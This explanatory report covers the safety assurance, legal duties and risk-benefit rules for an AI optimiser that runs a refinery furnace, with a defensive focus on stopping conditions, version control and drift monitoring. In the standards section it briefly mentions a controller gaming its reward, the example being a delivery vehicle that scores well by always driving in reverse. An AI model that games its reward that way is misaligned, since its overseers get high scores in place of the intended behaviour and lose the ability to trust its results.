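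Judging a system by its worst result creates a different problem, because some bad results are measurement errors. If one reading in 1,000 is false, there is a 63% chance of at least one false reading in the first 1,000, and if every bad result counted permanently, the system would eventually lose all authority. Eide and Holt therefore set a single bad score aside until someone confirms it. On a furnace, it would be safer to withdraw the system's control first and use the confirmation only to decide whether to restore it.

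They also distinguish taking away a system's authority from physically stopping the machine. When the optimiser's authority is removed, the furnace should keep running under its ordinary controllers, with targets that the operators have approved. A common design mistake is to freeze the optimiser's last output, which may be the dangerous one.

The stopping conditions for the furnace include a tube within 10°C of its limit, the loss of an important sensor, any exit from the domain, and a mismatch of more than 5% between fuel burned and heat absorbed. Each condition must return control to the operators within a minute in all 30 tests.

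Slow changes are harder to handle. If the conditions around a robot drift from those in which it was tested, Eide and Holt would retest it or redraw its domain without reducing its authority. That seems too lenient for a furnace, because the old evidence no longer covers the way it runs. The company could return the optimiser to giving advice while engineers repeat the tests, although this would use a little more fuel.

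Every new version of the model needs approval, even if the only change is newer training data. Eide and Holt require the new tests to include every confirmed failure of the old version. The furnace optimiser must again pass the full set of upsets, faults and simulated years, plus every past failure, and then spend two weeks in shadow mode. If a company retrained it every month, it would be in control only about half the time, which is a good reason to retrain rarely.

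The change log records each version, who approved it and why. The control system checks the model's digital fingerprint at every startup and must block any version that is not in the log. This protects against suppliers who update their products without telling the buyer, a problem Havtil found offshore.

Companies are more likely to overlook changes to the plant than changes to the model. New burners, a different crude oil or a relocated thermometer can make an unchanged model unreliable. The form that engineers complete before altering the furnace should therefore include a question about whether the alteration affects the optimiser.

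### What the methods and standards add

AMLAS mainly adds order and traceability. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each produces part of the safety argument. If the optimiser fails a test, engineers can trace the failure to the requirement or data behind it. The version by Imrie and colleagues adds a log of the reward formula and, after deployment, a record of whole sequences of bad behaviour. Those sequences can reveal that a controller scores well without doing what its designers wanted, as when a delivery vehicle always drives in reverse.

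AMLAS doesn't set pass marks. In the vehicle example, the 60% success rate came from the developers' knowledge of the task, and the only demonstration was in a simulator. A company can complete every stage carefully and still choose a requirement that is too weak, so it also needs a calculation like Pai's.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, connects AI to the existing standards for safety functions. It classifies uses of AI by how they affect a safety function, which helps a company decide how much evidence to collect. AI inside a trip belongs in the most demanding group. The furnace optimiser is outside the trip, but engineers still have to check whether it could interfere with the trip, for instance through a shared network. As a technical report, TR 5469 offers information but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which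 can set them.

DNV, the assurance company that advised Havtil, first issued its recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671, in 2023. It is useful to buyers who want an outside organisation to examine a supplier's claims and evidence. Like AMLAS, it is voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes it binding.

None of these documents replaces IEC 61508, which still governs the trip. Its second edition dates from 2010, and experts have spent years preparing a third. The furnace file should list the edition of every standard it relies on, and someone should check for newer editions at each approval. A certificate for the trip covers only the trip, although suppliers sometimes present one as if it also covered the software beside it.

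### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The amendments postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as some in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

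AI in such a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party assessment. Under the amended Act, safety components include any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, but not software used solely to optimise performance, with no bearing on safety. The furnace optimiser is meant to save fuel, but it could overheat a tube, so it probably counts as a safety component. The definition doesn't mention other safeguards, so whether the trip changes this is a question for a lawyer.

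Which duties apply also depends on the type of product. A refinery furnace may be pressure equipment, to which the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply directly. For machinery, such as a robot or a conveyor, the European Parliament and Council removed most of those duties to avoid regulating the same machine twice. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

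The 2006 machinery directive remains in force until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces it, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Under the new rules, a safety component with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning must undergo third-party assessment, according to IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*.

Lawyers may disagree about what "self-evolving" covers. The council gives a continuously updating algorithm as an example, whereas the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* includes AI-based safety systems in general. The term may or may not cover a model that stays fixed after training. The Regulation also defines "substantial modification", and Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that those who modify a machine will have to assess the risk.

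The change log could matter legally as well as operationally. High-risk systems already on the EU market before their deadline are exempt from the new duties unless their design later changes significantly. If a company installs its optimiser in 2027 and retrains it in 2029, it may have to show that the retraining did not significantly change the design. As of December 2026, companies that supply or use AI must already take measures to help their staff understand it.

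Norway, which is outside the EU, applies its existing petroleum safety rules to AI, including the duty to qualify new technology that was at issue in Equinor's dispute over Novos. A furnace at a Norwegian refinery would therefore already need most of this file. Northern Ireland is also outside the EU, but according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, the Machinery Regulation and its AI amendment apply there, while the rest of the Omnibus does not.

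### The finished file

| Record | Pass mark for the furnace | Reopen it when |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of function and authority | Two signals accepted, all others rejected | Anyone changes the software's permissions |
| Hazard log | Six kinds of error per target, and an independent safeguard for every fatal hazard | The plant changes or has a near miss |
| Calculation of the requirement | At most one fire in 10,000 years, and one dangerous response in 100 upsets | Upsets exceed five a year or the trip fails a test |
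| Operating domain | 20 hours of data per permitted combination, and 30 of 30 exits handled within a minute | Feed, fuel or weather moves outside the table |
| Data report and training plan | Tube temperature within 5°C for 95% of the time, and in ten past upsets | Someone replaces or moves a sensor |
| Verification plan and results | No dangerous response in 300 upsets, 60 simulated years or 30 variations of each sensor fault | The model changes |
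| Shadow report | No dangerous proposal in three months, and the 100 largest differences explained | The model changes (two weeks) |
| Adviser report | 30 of 30 simulated alarms handled in time | Staffing or alarms change |
| Limited-control report | No dangerous target, and no extra time within 20°C of the tube limit | Managers want wider limits |
| Stopping conditions | Control returned within a minute in 30 of 30 tests of each | Any condition fails to act |
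| Change log | Every running version approved, and every past failure retested | The model, the plant or a standard changes |
| Legal note | Every law and date checked within the past 12 months | A deadline passes or the design changes |
| Acceptance of the remaining risk | One named manager who did not build the optimiser signs | Any record above reopens |

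## How to weigh production gains against risk

The furnace file ends with a manager's signature accepting the remaining risk. The rest of the file helps the manager judge how large that risk is, but not whether the extra output justifies it. Four decision rules are in common use, and they give different answers even when everyone accepts the same figures.

In a hypothetical case, an optimiser earns a company £3 million a year but raises the frequency of an accident that would kill ten people from 1 to 3 in 100,000 years. That adds 0.0002 expected deaths a year, or an average of one every 5,000 years.

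| Rule | Question | Answer for the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Net cost-benefit | Is the gain worth more than the added harm? | Yes, by 7,500 to 1 |
| ALARP | Has the company added every safeguard whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate? | Acceptable only with those safeguards in place |
| At least as safe as before | Is the total risk no higher than it was? | No, unless the company reduces another risk by as much |
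| Fixed limits | Is everyone's risk below a set level? | Yes, if other hazards leave enough room |

### Netting the gain against the harm

Economists who favour cost-benefit analysis want to put money where it does the most good, so they need a common unit for lives and output. They usually base the value of preventing a death on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death. At that value, the optimiser's added harm of 0.0002 expected deaths a year costs £400.

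The official price per death rises with incomes and inflation. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives £1,336,800 in 2003 money, and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major-hazard sites and since withdrawn, gives about £1.65 million for 2008. If that second figure had grown by 3% a year, it would be about £2.8 million in 2026. At these three prices, the added harm is about £270, £330 and £560 a year, so the gain is between 5,400 and 11,200 times as large. The price would have to reach £15 billion per death for the harm to equal the gain.

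Other omissions from the calculation matter more than the value placed on a life. An accident that kills ten people will probably also destroy much of the plant. If that loss were £1.5 billion, similar to BP's at Texas City, the optimiser would add £30,000 a year in expected damage, 75 times the figure for deaths. The production gain would still be about 100 times the expected harm.

The accident frequencies are the least reliable part of the calculation. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, another withdrawn note for inspectors, warns that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. With the plant loss included, the optimiser stops paying for itself if it actually adds one accident in about 500 years, 100 times the estimated rate. An error that large is possible, since in the earlier example of safety layers, a fault that disabled both the operator's protection and the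 trip made the disaster a thousand times as frequent. The company could not rule out such an error by watching the plant, because by the rule of three that would take about 1,500 years without an accident. The decision therefore depends mainly on whether the safeguards are independent.

Some people also think that one accident that kills ten people is worse than ten accidents that kill one each. If the harm rose with the square of the number killed, the £400 would become £4,000, which changes little. HSE moved away from such formulas after research cast doubt on them, and preferred the average number of deaths a year.

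The sum also leaves out who gains and who bears the risk. The company gets the £3 million, while each of the ten people exposed gets an extra 2-in-100,000 chance of death a year, priced at £40. Defenders of netting reply that the company could pay everyone £40 and still keep nearly all the profit. But the rule doesn't require it to pay anyone, and a neighbour who would refuse £40 has no say.

### ALARP and gross disproportion

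British law deliberately favours safety over savings. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an underground roadway gave way, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may reject a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The rule's defenders think this is right because the employer creates the risk, keeps the profit and usually estimates both the cost and the risk.

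Neither the courts nor the regulator has defined "gross". HSE reports rules of thumb that date back to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Under these, a company would spend up to three times the value of the benefit to reduce risks to workers. For risks to the public, the limit is between two and ten times the benefit, depending on how high the risk is. At a factor of ten, a company would have to spend up to £20 million to prevent one expected death.

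A safeguard that removed the optimiser's added risk would have a safety benefit of £400 a year, so a factor of ten allows a cost of up to £4,000 a year. The safeguard would also prevent £30,000 a year in expected damage to the plant, and HSE requires the company to deduct this saving from the safeguard's cost. The company would therefore have to fit the safeguard if it cost up to £34,000 a year. If the optimiser's effect on accident frequency is ten times the estimate, this limit rises to £340,000 a year.

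Switching the optimiser off would also remove the added risk, but it would cost £3 million a year. HSE accepts continuing production losses as a cost of a safety measure, so on these figures the company could keep the optimiser but would have to run it with better protection.

Production losses are easy to overstate. If a company can fit a safeguard during planned maintenance, it can't count the output lost in a special shutdown as a cost of the safeguard. Oil left in the ground while engineers work on a platform isn't lost, because the company can sell it later. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that whether a company can afford a measure is irrelevant.

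Cost-benefit calculations can also justify surprisingly little spending on safety. HSE gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, and is expected once in 100,000 years. Eliminating that risk for 25 years is worth £9,283, so even if the company has to spend ten times the benefit, it need spend only about £93,000. A company that relied on that figure alone could reject almost any substantial engineering work.

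That is one reason HSE doesn't let companies rely on cost-benefit analysis alone. Companies must start from established good practice, meaning the precautions that regulators and industry already recognise as adequate for a hazard. They may use an alternative only if it is clearly at least as effective. They can't use a favourable cost-benefit result to justify breaching a specific legal duty, accepting an intolerable risk or doing plainly poor engineering. For example, if a separate high-level trip is good practice on a column, a company can't avoid fitting one by showing that an explosion is unlikely.

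Good practice is less helpful for learned controllers because little of it exists yet. For novel equipment, ONR treats existing good practice as a starting point and expects a more detailed justification. HSE said in June 2025 that it was reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles behind its limits on tolerable risk (HSE, 2025).

### At least as safe as before

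French railways use a simpler test called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). A new transport system must be no riskier overall than a comparable existing one. The optimiser fails this test because its risk of 3 in 100,000 is higher than the existing 1 in 100,000. Earnings don't count in the test, so the optimiser would fail even if it earned £3 billion.

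This rule is attractive because nobody has to put a price on a life or argue about what counts as gross disproportion. Passengers and neighbours keep the level of safety they already had. The word "overall" also lets a company accept more risk from one hazard if it removes at least as much from another. The optimiser, for example, would pass if its owner also prevented 0.0002 expected deaths a year elsewhere on the site.

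Even at £80 million per death prevented, the offset would cost only £16,000 a year, about half a percent of the annual gain from the optimiser. When the gain is this much larger than the cost, the company can usually afford to leave nobody worse off. The offset should protect the same people who face the added risk, though. Making the head office car park safer, for example, would not protect people living beside the plant.

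The rule takes the present level of risk as its standard, even if that level is terrible, so a badly run refinery could adopt a mediocre controller and pass. It also lets managers trade an entire safety improvement for more production. In the earlier temperature example, the company could raise the target by 3 degrees and still pass if it counted only time above the limit and the controller always performed well, even though operators would have half as long to deal with a cooling failure.

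A company also has to say whether it is keeping total risk or risk per tonne constant. For a fixed site with the same people around it, total risk is the better measure.

### Maximising output within a fixed limit

Engineers often prefer to set a fixed limit on tolerable risk. The optimiser can then maximise output within that limit, and everybody knows in advance what would count as a breach. A limit also protects individuals in a way that averages don't, because no amount of profit can justify exposing anyone to more risk than the limit allows.

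Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) repeats HSE's suggested limits of a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Someone who was always within range of the accident would face a 3 in 100,000 chance of dying from it each year, well below both limits. But the limits apply to a person's total risk from the site, so a neighbour who already faced 9 in 100,000 from its other hazards would now face 12 in 100,000, which is above the public limit.

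A second kind of limit applies to accidents that kill many people. HSE's withdrawn guidance treats a site as broadly acceptable if it scores below 520, which appears to mean expected deaths per million years. The optimiser would raise this accident's contribution from 100 to 300, leaving less room under the limit for the site's other accident risks.

Software set to maximise output within a limit will usually end up at the limit. If the only constraint were the workers' limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, the company could let this accident become 100 times as frequent as it was originally. With ten people exposed, that is one expected death every 100 years. Operating that close to the limit is hard to defend when the estimated frequency could be wrong by a factor of ten. Oil & Gas UK wants the gap between the estimated risk and the limit to be clearly larger than the uncertainty, which would rule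 out operating at the limit.

British regulators don't accept meeting a risk limit as sufficient. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says a risk can be low enough to attract little attention from inspectors and still break the law, because a cheap measure would have reduced it further. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a recent British review of nuclear regulation considered whether a fixed level of risk could automatically count as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), but preferred to rely on directions about what risk is tolerable.

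### Reverse ALARP

Oil & Gas UK rejects using the disproportion test to justify leaving an existing safeguard broken, which it calls reverse ALARP. For example, if a broken gas detector would cost £200,000 to replace and the platform closes in three years, the cost may look grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Good practice is still to repair the safeguard, since the company once thought it worth installing, unless the reason for it has disappeared, for example because the hazard has gone.

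HSE took a similar position in its withdrawn note. It expected companies to relax controls only in exceptional cases, such as when new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than people thought or when far fewer people are at risk. It also ruled out choosing a less protective option because it was much cheaper. ONR is slightly more flexible about old plants. It may accept that an upgrade isn't worthwhile if the plant's closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years, but this doesn't allow the company to remove existing protection.

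The best reason to make a company keep a safeguard that would cost too much to buy is that safeguards are worth more together than any one of them appears to be worth alone. In the earlier example of safety layers, the trip and the relief system each failed on one demand in 100, and all the layers together allowed one disaster in a million years. If the disaster would kill ten people and each death is valued at £2 million, removing either the trip or the relief system adds about £2,000 a year in expected harm. If each costs £30,000 a year to maintain, a manager can argue that the cost of keeping either one is disproportionate, even after multiplying the expected harm by ten. But removing both saves £60,000 a year and raises the frequency to one disaster in 100 years, which brings the expected harm to £200,000 a year.

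Two departments could each make a case for cutting a safeguard without knowing about the other's plan. Drift towards the safety boundary often happens this way, and AI offers new reasons to make such cuts. A maintenance manager might cut the testing of an emergency valve because a model now monitors it, while an operations manager removes a control-room post because software now prioritises the alarms. Either change may be reasonable if the replacement is demonstrably as good, but the company can't count profit from AI optimisation as evidence that it is.

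If the optimiser earns its £3 million by running closer to a temperature limit, it is unclear whether the lost margin counts as a safeguard that the company has removed. The guidance on relaxing controls seems to be about physical and procedural safeguards, so lawyers could argue either way. But the margin gave operators time to respond, so it is safer to treat it like any other protective layer.

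### Money spent where it saves few lives

Economists object that rules weighted towards safety can lead to more deaths. Slides from a meeting of Britain's pipeline operators (UKOPA, 2006) put the cost of subsea isolation valves at £80 million per life saved. These valves close on the seabed to stop a pipeline from feeding a fire on the platform above. If other measures could prevent a death for every £2 million spent, the same money could save 40 people. Fitting the valves may even move the danger to divers, who have to install them (Oil & Gas UK).

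The complaint that ALARP (keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable") can lead to disproportionately conservative decisions has become prominent in the nuclear industry. The British government's *Ways of Working* (2025) records it in feedback from companies. An official review led by John Fingleton argued that the principle had become weighted too far towards protection. The British Safety Council is somewhat suspicious of that argument in *Is workplace health safe in 2026*.

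The strength of the objection depends on where the money would otherwise go. A government that spends less on one road can make another one safer, but a company that saves £80 million by refusing a valve will more likely pay it to shareholders than to a hospital, so the refusal probably saves no lives. The objection is stronger inside a company, because safety engineers and maintenance crews are scarce, and documenting a trivial risk leaves them less time for work like the maintenance backlog that Norway's regulator found offshore. A company that ranked its possible safety measures by deaths prevented per pound, and started with the most effective, would answer most of the economists' case without abandoning ALARP.

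### The cost of waiting

Delay can also kill people. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, compared two policies for driverless cars. One allowed them on the road when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. The early start nearly always saved more lives across a wide range of assumptions about how quickly the technology would spread and improve. In some scenarios, it saved hundreds of thousands more.

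The argument for allowing self-driving cars early is that human drivers kill many people in every year of delay. Under the early policy, the cars are already slightly safer than human drivers on average when they are allowed on the road. They keep improving after that, and in some scenarios they improve faster because they are in use.

None of this supports the case for the £3 million optimiser, because it makes the accident more likely. Delaying it for a year costs the company £3 million and prevents 0.0002 expected deaths. Its supporters can fairly object to the lost money, but they can't argue that the delay puts lives at risk.

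The argument also applies to a system that makes a dangerous plant safer. Suppose a refinery has a one-in-fifty chance each year of an explosion that would kill 15 people, and a warning system would halve that chance. Each year without the system then means 0.15 more expected deaths. But suppose there is also a one-in-four chance that the system is flawed and doubles the chance of an explosion, perhaps because operators stop watching for themselves. The system would still prevent about 0.04 deaths a year on average, so if the only choice were now or never, the refinery should install it.

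Running a trial first would be better if it could reveal the flaw. Waiting six months would add about 0.02 expected deaths. The refinery would then install the system only if it was sound, which would raise the average number of deaths prevented to about 0.11 a year and make up for the delay within about three months. If the trial could not distinguish a sound system from a flawed one, waiting would achieve nothing. A company that wants to wait should therefore name the test it is waiting for, the result that would change its mind and the date it will decide.

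Starting early also makes less sense where errors are rare and severe. Engineers can correct a car's software after a few crashes, but refinery operators may discover a mistake only when it causes an explosion.

The regulator's rules can also favour adoption. In the withdrawn note, HSE expected companies to use new technology that reduced risk unless they could show unequivocally that the cost was grossly disproportionate. If AI leak detection is shown to reduce risk, companies may eventually have to justify not using it.

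### A procedure that keeps some of the margin

A company can use all four rules if it applies them in the right order. For the £3 million optimiser, it would first check that nobody's total risk exceeds the fixed limits and that the plant meets good practice. It would then fit every safeguard that costs less than the ALARP ceiling, and offset any risk that remained. Finally, it would consider whether the profit was worth having.

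Different people should approve safety and benefit. If one meeting considers both, people will compare £3 million with £400 and spend little time discussing the risk. The safety panel needs the reliability file and the cost of each possible safeguard, but it doesn't need the profit forecast unless somebody proposes to switch the optimiser off. The people who approve the benefit can check the £3 million against metered data from periods with the optimiser on and off. Many of the savings that companies report for AI are forecasts or unaudited, and if the benefit turns out to be £100,000, there is much less reason to accept any added risk.

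Once the optimiser is running, one named manager should be responsible for it, with the power to switch it off and a bonus that doesn't depend on its output. If production, maintenance and the supplier are each responsible for a part, they may all fail to notice that the safety margin has gone.

The owner's most useful tool is the log of target values, which records the time, size and author of every change. Someone outside production should read it each month and compare the average target with the one the safety panel approved. A drift of half a degree a month is too small to notice on any single day, but it would use up the 3 degrees in the temperature example within six months.

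The company should also decide, before it sees any gain, what share of the new margin to keep for safety. If it kept half in that example, managers could raise the target by 1.5 degrees and output would rise by 1.5%. Even allowing for the 1% of the time when the controller performs badly, the process would be above its limit about 0.013% of the time, less than a tenth as often as before. Operators would have nine minutes to respond to a cooling failure, down from twelve, so the company would have to confirm on a simulator that nine minutes is enough. No research shows that half is the right share. Setting a share early matters more than the exact figure, because the extra output will already be in the accounts when anyone discusses it later.

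The company also needs a numerical threshold for withdrawing the optimiser. If the plant's protective layers are unchanged, an optimiser that triples the frequency of accidents probably does so by tripling the demands on those layers. A trip that used to act twice a year would then act about six times. The company could return the optimiser to an advisory role if the trip acts five times in a year. That would happen by chance about once in 19 years if the demand rate had not changed, while a real tripling would have about a 70% chance of triggering the withdrawal in the first year. A false alarm that suspends the optimiser for a month would cost £250,000, so false alarms would cost about £13,000 a year on average.

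The safety panel should decide when the optimiser may take control again, after someone has explained the demands. The site should also switch the optimiser off if anyone bypasses the trip or raises its setting. For the first year or two, the site's budget should leave out the £3 million, because a manager who has already committed the money will find it much harder to switch the optimiser off.
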